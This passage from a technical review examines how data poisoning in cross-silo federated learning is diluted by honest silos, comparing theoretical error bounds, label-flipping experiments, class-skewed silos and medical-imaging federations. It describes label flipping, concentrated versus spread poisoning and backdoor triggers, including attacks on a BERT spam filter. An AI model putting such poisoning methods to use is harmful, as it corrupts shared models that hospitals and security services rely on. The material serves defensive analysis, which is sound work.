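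*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, considers federated learning without a server. Each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network, using weights that give every participant the same total influence. The error is still of order $\delta^2A^2$ however the network is arranged, so dilution works across the whole federation even though no participant communicates with all the others. Robust rules depend instead on the share of poisoned participants in each neighbourhood, which can be much higher than in the whole federation. In one test network, a single poisoned participant is a tenth of the federation but a third of what some of its neighbours average.

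### Poisoned silos and poisoned records

The dilution claim has two halves, one about silos and one about the users inside them. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, analysed a model with the same two levels. An attacker controls all the data in $f$ of the $N$ silos. In each of the other silos, which hold $m$ samples apiece, the attacker controls $b$ samples. The attacker can put any data there, with any features as well as any labels. The smallest excess loss that a method can guarantee in general, up to constant factors, is

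$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{N}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right).$$

"Excess loss" means the honest silos' average loss on clean data, minus the lowest value it could have. The other symbols are as follows.

- $\zeta^2$ measures heterogeneity between silos. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest silo's gradient and the honest average.
- $\sigma^2$ measures variation inside a silo. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between one clean sample's gradient and the gradient of its silo.
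- $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Formally, $\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(F(\theta) - F^*)$, where $F^*$ is the minimum. This condition rules out flat places with a high loss, so here a small gradient does guarantee a nearly optimal model.

The ratio $b/m$ is the poison share inside a silo, not the compromised share of its users.

### Two situations that the server cannot tell apart

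The lower bound again comes from two indistinguishable situations, an argument both groups adapted from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. The example has five silos, one of them poisoned, and a model with one parameter. Each silo's data consist of a single repeated number $x$, and its loss is $\frac{\mu}{4}(\theta - x)^2$. Four silos have $x = 0$ and the fifth has $x = 4\zeta/\mu$.

1. In the first situation, the fifth silo is poisoned. The honest silos all hold 0, so the best parameter is 0.
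2. In the second, the fifth silo is honest and one of the others is poisoned. The honest silos hold 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the best parameter is their average, 1.

Both situations are possible, because the honest silos in the second one differ by no more than $\zeta^2$ allows. The server receives the same information in both and must give the same answer. The safest answer is 0.5, which costs an excess loss of $\zeta^2/(16\mu)$ either way, and any other answer does worse in one of the two. For $f$ poisoned silos out of $N$, the same calculation gives at least

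$$\frac{f}{4(N-f)}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The second term of the error comes from repeating the argument inside one silo, with $m-b$ records at 0 and $b$ records some distance away. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a lower bound from a similar pair of problems. The two problems have different best solutions, but a robust rule can return the same result for both.

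### The guarantee needs trimming

Farhadkhani and colleagues reach the optimal error by using the trimmed mean twice. Each silo computes a gradient for every one of its samples, discards the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for each parameter, and averages the rest. The server then does the same with the silos' gradients, trimming $f$ values at each end.

Plain averaging has no such guarantee in this model. If the fifth silo in the example held 1,000 instead of 4, the average would rise from 0.8 to 200, and a larger number would raise it further. The trimmed mean would discard the outlier and return 0. The upper bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues is therefore not evidence for dilution under plain averaging, though their lower bound applies to every method, including plain averaging. Peng and colleagues can prove a bound for plain averaging because their attacker changes only labels, which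 keeps $A$ finite.

The constants in these bounds also leave a wide range. With one poisoned silo and no other poisoned records, the proofs put the optimal error between 0.005 and 0.38 times $\zeta^2/\mu$ for 50 silos, and between 0.06 and 8 times $\zeta^2/\mu$ for 5 silos.

Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain the same order of error even if the $f$ silos send arbitrary updates. So an attacker who controls all of a silo's data can do as much harm against their method, up to a constant, as one who controls its updates. They conclude that defences against arbitrary updates are not excessive for a federation where poisoned data is the only concern.

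Poisoned silos can also slow training. Averaging over $N$ honest silos reduces the noise in the gradients, so training needs fewer rounds. With $f$ poisoned silos, the part of the number of rounds due to noise is proportional to $(1+f)/N$. If nine of 50 silos were poisoned, averaging would help about as much as it does with five silos that are all honest.

### Concentrated and spread poison

The two terms let us compare the placements. Suppose the attacker controls a share $s$ of all samples. Under concentrated placement, the attacker fills whole silos, so $f/N = s$ and the error is of order $s\,\zeta^2/\mu$. Under spread placement, every silo has the same poison share, so $b/m = s$ and the error is of order $s\,\sigma^2/\mu$.

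Concentrated poison is therefore worse if silos differ from one another more than the samples inside a silo do. Poison does its damage by passing for honest data. If honest hospitals differ greatly, a poisoned silo can shift the model a long way and still look like an unusual hospital. Those differences do not help hide a poisoned record, because it has to look like an unusual record from its own hospital.

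The formula gives concentrated poisoning the larger bound only if $\zeta^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that concentrated poisoning is the stronger threat in practice because real silos often differ significantly, but silos can differ significantly without meeting that condition. Averages usually vary less than the individuals behind them. If each hospital treats the full range of patients, one patient's gradient will probably be further from the hospital's average than that average is from the other hospitals', so spread poison would have the larger bound. Their claim is safer for federations of specialist clinics that each see mostly one disease.

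### One poisoned silo among 50 and among 5

The error for plain averaging contains the square of the poisoned share, $\delta^2$, while the optimal error of Farhadkhani and colleagues contains the share itself, $f/N$. For one poisoned silo, the factors are as follows.

| | 50 silos | 5 silos | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta^2$ (multiplies $A^2$, or $\xi^2$ if the two are similar) | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 100 times |
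| $f/N$ (multiplies $\zeta^2/\mu$) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 times |

Plain averaging appears to beat the optimum only because the factors multiply different measures of heterogeneity. $\xi$ bounds the largest distance between an honest silo and the average, while $\zeta^2$ bounds the mean of the squared distances. If 48 honest silos agree and one is far away, the mean square stays small because the distant silo is only one of 49, but $\xi$ must be at least that silo's full distance from the average.

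The lower-bound example has this form. With 50 silos, the odd silo's gradient is $6.9\,\zeta$ from the honest average, so $\xi = 6.9\,\zeta$. Then $\delta^2\xi^2$ is $0.019\,\zeta^2$, almost the same as $(f/N)\,\zeta^2 = 0.02\,\zeta^2$. With 5 silos, the two values are $0.09\,\zeta^2$ and $0.2\,\zeta^2$. The results are consistent because $\xi^2$ accounts for the factor of $f/N$ by which they seem to differ.

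If the honest silos instead all lie about equally far from their average, $\xi$ is close to $\zeta$. Because of the square, dilution then improves a hundredfold between 5 and 50 silos, provided that $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. A federation that knows only the mean square can't assume the distances are similar, because most of the heterogeneity could come from a single member.

### Performance on new patients

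A model may do worse on new patients than on the records the silos trained it on, and the difference is called the generalisation error. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied how poisoning affects this error. They asked how much the trained model's loss on any example could change if one training record in an honest silo were replaced. If the change is always small, the model can't depend heavily on any one record, so the generalisation error must also be small.

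For convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl, they prove that under data poisoning the change is at most

$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{N-f} + \frac{1}{(N-f)\,m}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $C$ the greatest possible length of a gradient and $T$ the number of steps. They also prove that the worst case is of this order. The second term is the ordinary effect of one record among $(N-f)\,m$, and the first is the cost of tolerating poisoned silos. With one poisoned silo, the first term is 0.02 for 50 silos and 0.25 for 5. If every silo has 1,000 records, it is a thousand times as large as the second term in both cases.

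The bound applies to a robust rule that averages the $N-f$ updates closest to one another. Its first term arises because changing a single record can change which updates the rule selects. For example, suppose three silos send gradients of 0, $-1$ and 0.999. The rule averages the closest two, 0 and 0.999. If one changed record moves the first gradient from 0 to $-0.001$, the closest two become $-0.001$ and $-1$, and the model moves in the opposite direction. The simple average would barely change. Boudou and colleagues describe the first term as extra instability compared with simple averaging, but they note that simple averaging offers no guarantee on the training loss when silos misbehave. The bound for wrong labels is an exception because it relies on a finite $A$.

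When silos may send arbitrary updates, the first term grows to at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(N-2f)}$ if at least a third of the silos misbehave. For two bad silos out of five, that is 1.4 instead of 0.67, ignoring constant factors. A silo that writes its own updates can watch training and respond to a tiny change in the honest average with an enormous update, whereas a silo with poisoned data fixes its dataset in advance and still sends gradients of a smooth loss.

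This supports the distinction that Shejwalkar and colleagues draw between data poisoning and model poisoning. The proof covers one bad silo in a federation of three, but not fractions below a third, such as one in five. For those smaller fractions, the evidence is a simulation with 15 silos, in which arbitrary updates did more damage than the worst data poisoning for every number of bad silos from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether the gap below a third is more than a constant factor.

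### Harm that an average hides

The bounds on training error all concern a loss averaged over the honest silos, and a targeted attack may barely change that average. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyze only untargeted attacks and leave targeted ones for future work.

One older theorem does concern a single chosen example. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, consider an attacker who controls $k$ of $N$ data providers and can corrupt a share $p$ of what each submits. For any learning method, if the trained model would sometimes get the example wrong without an attack, the attacker can raise the probability of an error by order $pk/N$. When the original labels are free of noise, the attack works with correct labels alone.

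The increase is about $\frac{pk}{N}$ times half the variance of the outcome. For an example that the model gets wrong in 30% of training runs, the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. One fully controlled silo then adds about 2 percentage points to that error rate in a federation of five and 0.2 in a federation of fifty. Adding silos dilutes this effect too, but only in proportion to their number. The theorem gives a minimum increase that an attacker can always achieve, so a more specialised attack may do far more damage.

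The honest loss $F$ is an average over honest records, none of which carries a backdoor's trigger, so it does not measure what the model does when the trigger is present. The gradient of $F$ can be exactly zero, and so satisfy every bound on it, while the model classifies every scan with the attacker's mark as healthy.

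## The 50-silo experiment behind the claim

The theorems describe how damage grows with the poisoned share, but their constants are too loose to predict how much accuracy a model would lose. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy in a simulated federation of 50 silos. Their conclusion that data poisoning has no impact on cross-silo training is based on this experiment alone, which takes up a short section and one graph in a paper mostly about phones.

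### Silos, users and flipped labels

All 50 silos, each with the same number of users, took part in every round. The attacker controlled a percentage of all users. Each compromised user gave their silo 100 times as much data as an average user has, all of it mislabeled.

The silos trained models on two image datasets. FEMNIST contains 671,585 letters and digits in 62 classes, handwritten by 3,400 people. CIFAR10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. The paper uses a third dataset, Purchase, which contains shoppers' records in 100 classes, only in its simulations of phones. Slides by Houmansadr, one of the paper's four authors, titled *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, also list only FEMNIST and CIFAR10 for silos.

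The attacker had two ways to choose wrong labels. Static flipping reverses the numbering of the classes, so in CIFAR10 class 0 becomes class 9 and class 1 becomes class 8. For dynamic flipping, the attacker first trains a stand-in for the shared model on whatever clean data is available, then relabels each sample with the class the stand-in gives the lowest probability. Dynamic flipping works less well if the stand-in's architecture differs from the shared model's, which an outsider might not know. Neither method was better on every dataset, so the authors tried both and plotted the stronger attack.

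The experiment measured attack impact as the model's best accuracy in any round without the attack, minus its best accuracy in any round under attack. This can hide damage. If a model under attack reached 82% halfway through training and then fell to 60% as the poisoned data took effect, only the 82% would count. The measure suits a server that tests every round's model on clean data and keeps the best one, but a server that keeps the last model could end up with a much less accurate one. The experiment also left out targeted and clean-label attacks.

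### A graph without numbers

The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023), reprints the graph with readable axes. The graph shows results with 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of users compromised. It has one curve for plain averaging and one for each of three robust rules: norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages the updates that lie closest to one another. The caption calls the impact of all the attacks negligible, and Houmansadr sums up the result as "No impact even with 10% compromised clients".

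Neither the graph nor the text gives a value for any of these losses. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 points, so a loss of one or two points would hardly show. The authors' wording doesn't establish how large the losses were, because they use such words loosely. They call a loss of about five points "very low" in their tests on phones, but describe a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant when they explain why untargeted attacks matter. The graph is good evidence that the models did not collapse, but it can't rule out small losses.

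It is also unclear which placement the graph shows. According to the caption, it covers both concentrated and spread placement. According to the text, it shows only the concentrated case, and the authors add that they saw the same results when they spread the compromised users evenly.

### Which compromised shares are realistic

The 10% point is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. They put the limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, whereas earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. They took these limits from surveys of real systems and expert discussions, including a workshop at Google.

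Their argument for such low limits is about phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices. To poison updates on a large scale, the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hijacked ones, or slip malicious code into a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's security checks and keep up with changes to the training software. They argue that anyone able to do all this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

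Little of this carries over to silos. A 0.1% limit on silos would be meaningless, since one silo in a federation of 100 is already 1%, so the authors apply percentages to the silos' users instead. But a bank customer does not need to hijack a phone to make strange transfers, and a hospital clerk with access to the records system might be able to alter far more than 0.1% of patients' records. The 0.1% limit may still be reasonable for outsiders who act one account at a time, but the authors assume it for silos without giving a separate argument.

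### Comparing the result with the arithmetic

For each point on the graph, the poison-share formula gives the fraction of the average that comes from poisoned data. The calculation below assumes that each silo has many users and that each compromised user contributes 100 times the normal amount of data. In the concentrated case, the attacker fills one silo before starting on the next.

| Compromised users | Silos they would fill | Poison share, concentrated with equal weights | Poison share, spread (or concentrated with size weights) |
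|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.7% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 5 | 10% | 92% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues do not say which weights the server used. They probably used equal weights, because they describe the rule as a simple average and argue elsewhere that the server cannot see how much data a client has.

With equal weights, the concentrated result agrees well with the arithmetic. Even at the last point, only a tenth of the average is poisoned. In the parabola model, a shift of that size makes the honest silos lose 1% of what they would lose by adopting the attacker's model outright. The poisoned silos could have had more influence than this, because a silo with 100 times as much data takes 100 times as many training steps per round. The appendix lists training settings only for the phone simulations, but if the silos used the same ones, a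 clean CIFAR10 silo took 250 steps per round and a fully poisoned one took 25,000. A negligible loss despite the extra training would strengthen the case for dilution.

The authors credit the many honest silos for this result, but at the first three points the attacker does not have enough users to fill one silo. At 1%, the compromised users make up half of one silo and supply 99% of its data, but that silo still has only a fiftieth of the vote. The poison share barely rises between 0.1% and 1%, from 1.7% to 2.0%, so these points mostly test a single bad silo among 50. Only the 10% point tests several fully poisoned silos, with five against 45 honest ones.

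The experiment always used 50 silos, so we can only infer how dilution works in smaller federations. One poisoned silo among ten contributes 10% of the average, the same as five among 50, which gives some reason to expect dilution to work there too. One among five contributes 20%, which is outside the tested range. All 50 silos were the same size, so the experiment also didn't test dominant silos.

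It probably also understates how much real silos differ. The authors do not say how they assigned users to silos. If they assigned them at random, each FEMNIST silo would have held handwriting from dozens of people, so the silos would have been much alike even though individual writers differ. Hospitals with different patients and different scanners would be less similar.

### The puzzle of spread placement

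The result for spread placement is much harder to explain. At a compromised share of 10%, honest users outnumber compromised ones nine to one, but the compromised users supply 100 samples for every nine honest ones, so about 92% of each silo's labels are wrong. Under static flipping, a classifier trained on such data should learn the wrong labels and fail on almost every clean image. Averaging the models from 50 silos with the same mixture cannot correct this. Even at a compromised share of 1%, half of the labels are wrong, which is the threshold at which a classifier would start to learn the wrong labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless report the same negligible impact as in the concentrated case. They attribute this to honest users far outnumbering compromised ones, but the effect on training depends on how many samples each group supplies.

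One possible explanation is that the poisoned samples vary little, since most are noisy copies of the compromised users' own images. At 10%, 92% of the samples come from about a tenth of the original images. A flexible network might memorise the wrong labels for those images and their copies and still classify other images correctly. An attacker who could supply thousands of different images would do more damage.

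It is also possible that the spread runs covered only the smaller compromised shares, or that the silos received less poisoned data than the text implies. Training a single model on one silo's data would help to decide, since every silo has the same mixture under spread placement. If that model did not fail, the protection would come from how neural networks handle this kind of poison rather than from federated learning.

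At the realistic limit of 0.1%, the result is unsurprising, because a poison share of 9% is far below the tipping point. But the flat curve out to 10% is not convincing evidence that poison spread across silos is harmless at that level.

### Phones have an extra protection

In the phone simulations, the server chose 50 of 34,000 clients in each round for FEMNIST, 25 of 1,000 for CIFAR10 and 25 of 5,000 for Purchase. Under plain averaging, the shared models reached the following accuracies.

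| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives different ones for FEMNIST, where accuracy falls from 82.3% by about five points under data poisoning and two under model poisoning. Both versions appear in the manuscript that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and Shejwalkar's thesis repeats the results section's figures. The introduction's figures are more believable because they show model poisoning doing more harm than data poisoning on all three datasets, as one would expect. But the paper is also inconsistent about accuracy without an attack. For Purchase, it is 85.4% in the introduction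 and 81.2% in the appendix, a gap much larger than the supposed effect of data poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to the random choice of clients. With 0.1% of the FEMNIST clients compromised, one turns up in about one round in 20, and the other 19 rounds are clean. (For CIFAR10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the simulation presumably treated the share as a probability.)

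Silos have no such clean rounds, but this may matter less than it seems for data poisoning. When the server chooses fewer clients per round, a compromised client appears less often but makes up a larger part of the average when it does. Over many rounds, 0.1% of clients have 0.1% of the total weight, however many the server chooses each time. The authors tested this with 1% of clients compromised, choosing 10 to 70 clients per round for FEMNIST and 10 to 40 for CIFAR10. The number chosen had no noticeable effect on data poisoning. Model poisoning under plain averaging became more harmful as the number rose, because one appearance is enough to stop the model from learning. So the random choice of clients protects phones mainly against model poisoning, which the authors did not test on silos.

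The more important difference for data poisoning is the weight of a single compromised participant. One phone among 34,000 has a negligible share of the total weight, while one silo among 50 has 2%. If 0.1% of users are compromised and all belong to one silo, the poison share is 1.7% in every round, 17 times what it would be for 0.1% of phones.

### Limiting how much data each user contributes

The phone attacks in the table used far more poisoned data than the authors consider realistic. Each compromised client trained on 20,000 samples for FEMNIST and Purchase, and on 50,000 for CIFAR10. An honest client had about 20 samples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR10, so the attacker had about a thousand times as many. The authors set the practical limit at 100 times as many because a phone cannot process much more in one round, and a silo could notice and remove a contribution much larger than the average.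 The limit for silos therefore depends on some inspection of the data, although the experiment otherwise assumes that silos accept whatever their users send.

In the phone simulations, Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the amount of poisoned data per compromised client, from the same amount as an honest client holds to 1,000 times as much for CIFAR10 and 10,000 times for FEMNIST. More poisoned data did slightly more damage. They call the damage negligible at 1,000 times the average when up to 1% of clients are compromised. That range includes the FEMNIST attack for which they elsewhere report a loss of two or five points, which again suggests that they count as "negligible" some losses an operator might care about. At 100 times the average or less, they found negligible losses even with 10% of clients compromised.

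They conclude from this that limiting the size of each client's dataset is a simple and highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning, without complicated robust rules. But the evidence comes entirely from phones, where extra data has a different effect than it does in a silo. If all clients have equal weights, a phone with 100 times the normal amount of data still counts as one phone, and the extra data can only make its update larger. Inside a silo, a user's extra samples mix with everyone else's and can outnumber them, so the amount of data should matter more.

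In a silo, the limit would have to apply to each user. Limiting a hospital's total number of records would not stop a few compromised patients from supplying most of them. If 1% of users were compromised, a limit of ten times the average would keep the poisoned share of the data well below the tipping point. If 10% were compromised, they could still poison 53% of the data under that limit, so the hospital would need a stricter one.

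A strict limit would also reduce the influence of some honest data. Patients with chronic illnesses have many more records than average, and the hospital would have to discard some of those records or give them less weight in training. A per-user limit also works only if one person cannot easily pose as many users. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the service already keeps out fake accounts, but a bank that lets one person open a hundred accounts would have to apply the limit to each person rather than each account.

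## Data-poisoning experiments with fewer silos and unlike data

The 50-silo experiment does not show what happens when one silo is a tenth or a quarter of the federation, or when the silos hold different kinds of data. Later experiments on untargeted data poisoning cover both cases. They mostly support dilution when the silos' data are alike and no more than about a tenth of the silos are compromised. Dilution fails when a compromised silo holds most of the examples of some class.

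### Compromised shares of 10% and more

Peng and colleagues tested their theorems on ten equally weighted silos, one of which had poisoned labels. They trained a softmax regression and a small neural network with two layers of 50 neurons on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They also trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to classify the photographs in CIFAR10.

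The poisoned silo used static and dynamic flipping, as in the 50-silo experiment. Dynamic flipping is stronger here because the attacker uses the current shared model instead of a stand-in. However, the attacker is weaker in another respect, because each silo sends only one gradient per round and extra poisoned data can't lengthen its update.

When Peng and colleagues divided the data at random, plain averaging stayed close to its normal accuracy for both neural networks. It was visibly less accurate than the robust rules only for softmax regression, a rigid model of the kind that wrong labels tend to damage most. This agrees with the last point on the 50-silo graph, where the attacker had enough users to fill five silos. Peng and colleagues also tried poisoning two and three of the ten silos, and every method lost accuracy as the number rose.

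Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, measured how quickly the loss grows. They trained two security filters across 20 silos, all of which took part in every round. One filter separates spam from ordinary text messages, using multilingual BERT, a pre-trained language model with 167 million parameters, and a dataset of 52,692 messages. The other separates Android malware from harmless apps, using a convolutional network and a dataset of 8,510 apps. Half of each dataset is malicious. The attacker flipped every label in the compromised silos but added no data. The attack impact, in percentage points, was as follows.

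| Compromised silos | Spam filter | Malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.06 ± 0.09 | −0.01 ± 0.13 |
| 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.9 ± 1.8 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 6.6 ± 12.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 20.0 ± 15.7 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 50.2 ± 1.5 | 3.6 ± 0.4 |

One compromised silo had no measurable effect, and two had a small effect. With four, the spam filter lost 6.6 points on average, but the spread was almost twice that. If the spread covers the last ten rounds of training, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the filter worked well in some rounds and badly in others. The 50-silo experiment counted only the best round, so it could have missed swings like these.

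With eight compromised silos, the spam filter was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on this dataset. The malware filter lost less than four points under the same attack. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared seven types of model with 10 and 100 clients, and also found that some types withstand label flipping better than others. A compromised share that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

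Bi and colleagues regard data poisoning as practical only if the attacker controls at most 5% of clients, which is exactly one silo in their federation. In a federation with fewer than 20 members, this limit would rule out any attack.

The number of compromised silos also does not reliably show how much weight they had. Bi and colleagues gave the silos random sizes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 1. With 20 silos, the largest holds 18% of the data on average and the smallest holds 0.25%. The server used a weighted average, so one compromised silo could have had far more or far less than 5% of the weight. The paper does not report the sizes of the compromised silos, so the first row of the table is weak evidence about an attack on the largest silo.

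They also tried spread placement, flipping 10% of the labels in all 20 silos, and the impact was again negligible. This result is easier to interpret than the spread-placement result from the 50-silo experiment because the poison share is clearly 10%, far below the tipping point.

A much larger benchmark adds little on this question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, in settings that included a federation with four compromised clients out of 20. Label flipping lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 91.5% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR10. These figures are averages over many aggregation rules, and the tables give no separate figure for label flipping against plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues also used a targeted form of label flipping, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label to assign.

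### When silos hold different classes

Peng and colleagues also gave each of their ten silos a single class. Every aggregation rule was then much less accurate than plain averaging is without an attack. Plain averaging still had the highest accuracy, and the trimmed mean failed.

They then varied how unevenly the digits were spread across the silos and how many labels the attacker flipped in the poisoned silo. A parameter $\beta$ controls the unevenness. At $\beta = 5$ the silos have similar mixtures of digits, while at $\beta = 0.01$ a few silos hold most images of a given digit. The table shows the accuracy of the two-layer network on MNIST, in per cent, under static flipping.

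| $\beta$ | Averaging, no flips | Averaging, 60% flipped | Averaging, 80% flipped | Averaging, 100% flipped | Best robust rule, 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 (LFighter) |
| 1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 94.3 (LFighter) |
| 0.1 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 92.8 | 83.3 | 94.5 (LFighter) |
| 0.05 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 (FABA) |
| 0.03 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 83.1 | 94.0 (LFighter) |
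| 0.01 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 88.3 | 85.1 | 82.8 (centred clipping) |

Dilution works in the first two rows. One silo in ten has only wrong labels, and the model loses at most 0.3 points, about as much as accuracy varies along those rows anyway. In the other four rows, the same attack lowers the accuracy of plain averaging by between 9 and 11 points. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so this is roughly the loss one would expect if the model stopped recognising one digit and classified the other nine as well as before. This is only an inference, because Peng and colleagues do not give the accuracy for each digit.

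The majority effect would explain why the attack does so little until the attacker has flipped more than 60% of the labels. Any correctly labelled images of the same digit in other silos raise the number of flips the attacker needs.

The last column helps separate damage that a better rule could have prevented from damage that it couldn't. LFighter is a robust rule that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups. It reached about 94% under the full attack at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.03$, and FABA did about as well at $\beta = 0.05$. The nine honest silos must therefore have had enough good images of all ten digits in these cases. Plain averaging lost about ten points because the poisoned silo outweighed the honest data on part of the task.

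When each silo holds one class, the nine honest silos have no examples of the tenth class, so they cannot compensate for the poisoned one. Even if the server identified and excluded the poisoned silo, the model could not recognise that class. The same would happen if the tenth silo left the federation. Much of the loss in this experiment therefore comes from missing honest data rather than from the attack itself.

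Plain averaging finishes first at $\beta = 0.01$ because it starts ahead, not because it resists the attack better. The robust rules are already behind when nobody attacks, since they discard or shorten honest updates that look unusual. The trimmed mean reaches only 80.1%, FABA and LFighter about 87% and centred clipping 91.6%, compared with 94.6% for plain averaging. Under the full attack, plain averaging loses 9.5 points, as much as any of the others.

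At $\beta = 0.03$, LFighter scored 85.2% without an attack and 94.0% with every label in one silo flipped. It probably discards a silo's update in both cases, but the discarded update is bad only in the second. A federation that is rarely attacked could lose more from such a rule than it gains.

### The poison share within a class

These results suggest that the overall poison share is the wrong number to look at when silos differ. Let $w_i$ be the weight of silo $i$ and $q_{i,k}$ the fraction of its samples that truly belong to class $k$. If silo $p$ mislabels all its samples of that class, the poison share within the class is roughly

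$$s_k = \frac{w_p\, q_{p,k}}{\sum_i w_i\, q_{i,k}} .$$

If every silo has the same mixture of classes, $s_k$ equals $w_p$, and the usual dilution calculation applies. But $s_k$ is 1 if silo $p$ is the only source of class $k$, however small $w_p$ is.

Suppose ten hospitals have equal weights. In nine of them 1% of patients have a rare tumour, and in the tenth, a specialist clinic, 40% do. The clinic has 10% of the weight in the average, but 40/49, or 82%, of the weighted tumour cases. If someone relabels the clinic's tumour cases as benign, the shared model will probably learn to call the tumour benign. The federation would need more than 40 general hospitals before their correctly labelled cases outweighed the clinic's.

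The problem would barely show in overall accuracy, because only 4.9% of the patients in this example have the tumour and a model that missed every case would lose at most 4.9 percentage points. The same can happen to patients who share an age range or a type of scanner if one hospital supplies most of their records. Fung and colleagues' experiment with 1s and 7s is a small-scale example.

Poisoning is also hard for a server to detect. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on a defence against label flipping, points out that a silo with flipped labels can send an update of ordinary size. An unusual direction is also weak evidence of poisoning, since the specialist clinic's update would stand out even if all its labels were right.

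Combining predictions instead of parameters changes how much influence each client has. *BRFID* (2026) describes a network-intrusion detector in which three clients each contribute 100 decision trees to a shared forest. Each type of attack has a main client that receives 60% of the examples, and the compromised client labels attacks as harmless. In a simple vote among the trees, that client would have only a third of the votes on every type of attack, including those for which it holds most of the examples. The other clients' trees could outvote it if they had been trained on enough of those attacks to recognise them.

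Dilution can still work when silos hold unlike data. Bi and colleagues also varied the mix of malicious and harmless examples from silo to silo, with all the labels in one of the 20 silos flipped. The spam filter never lost more than 0.13 points. The malware filter lost 1.34 points in the most uneven split, although the paper's summary gives the impact of practical attacks as at most 0.14. This loss may be noise, because the malware filter gained 1.09 points in another run, with half of one silo's labels flipped. With only two classes and 20 silos, one silo is unlikely to hold most of either class, so the formula predicts little damage.

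### Medical centres

Real medical centres provide a harder test because the differences between them are not simulated. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* covers a federation of four centres in which an attacker adds noise to one centre's data. The model produces images, and their errors are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), the brightness scale of CT scans, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. The results below are for plain averaging.

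| Poisoned centre | Noise level | Average error at the other centres |
|---|---|---|
| C (21 patients) | 100% | 504 HU at A, 841 HU at B, 682 HU at D |
| D (29 patients) | 100% | more than 740 HU at all three |
| D (29 patients) | 50% | as high as 229 HU |

Errors of several hundred units make the images useless. At a noise level of 10%, the errors were mostly close to those without an attack, though they were noticeably larger for some combinations of centres. Dilution therefore limited the damage from mild corruption of one centre in four but failed completely against severe corruption. The damage was greatest when the attacker poisoned a centre with a lot of data.

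By contrast, the malware filter withstood label flipping even when 40% of its silos had only wrong labels. The results may differ partly because one centre in four is a large share, and partly because noise changes the images themselves, so the limit on how far wrong labels can pull a model doesn't apply. Replacing the mean with the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, often brought the error back to its normal level even at 100% noise. With only one of the four centres poisoned, the median was apparently close enough to the honest updates.

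When centre C was poisoned, centre B's error was two-thirds higher than centre A's, although both used the same shared model. The average error over the three honest centres would be 676 HU, which overstates the harm to A and understates the harm to B.

In smaller datasets, an overall score can hide the harm to one hospital. The heart-disease dataset that Malkani used has 254 test patients: 104 in Cleveland, 89 in Hungary, 45 at the VA hospital and 16 in Switzerland. The score weights each hospital by its number of test patients. If accuracy fell by 40 points in Switzerland and stayed the same elsewhere, the overall score would fall by 2.5 points, less than the 2.7-point standard deviation that Malkani found between training runs with different random seeds and no attack. Reporting accuracy for each hospital would show the drop, but in Switzerland it would represent only six or seven patients.

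## Experiments with backdoors and other targeted attacks

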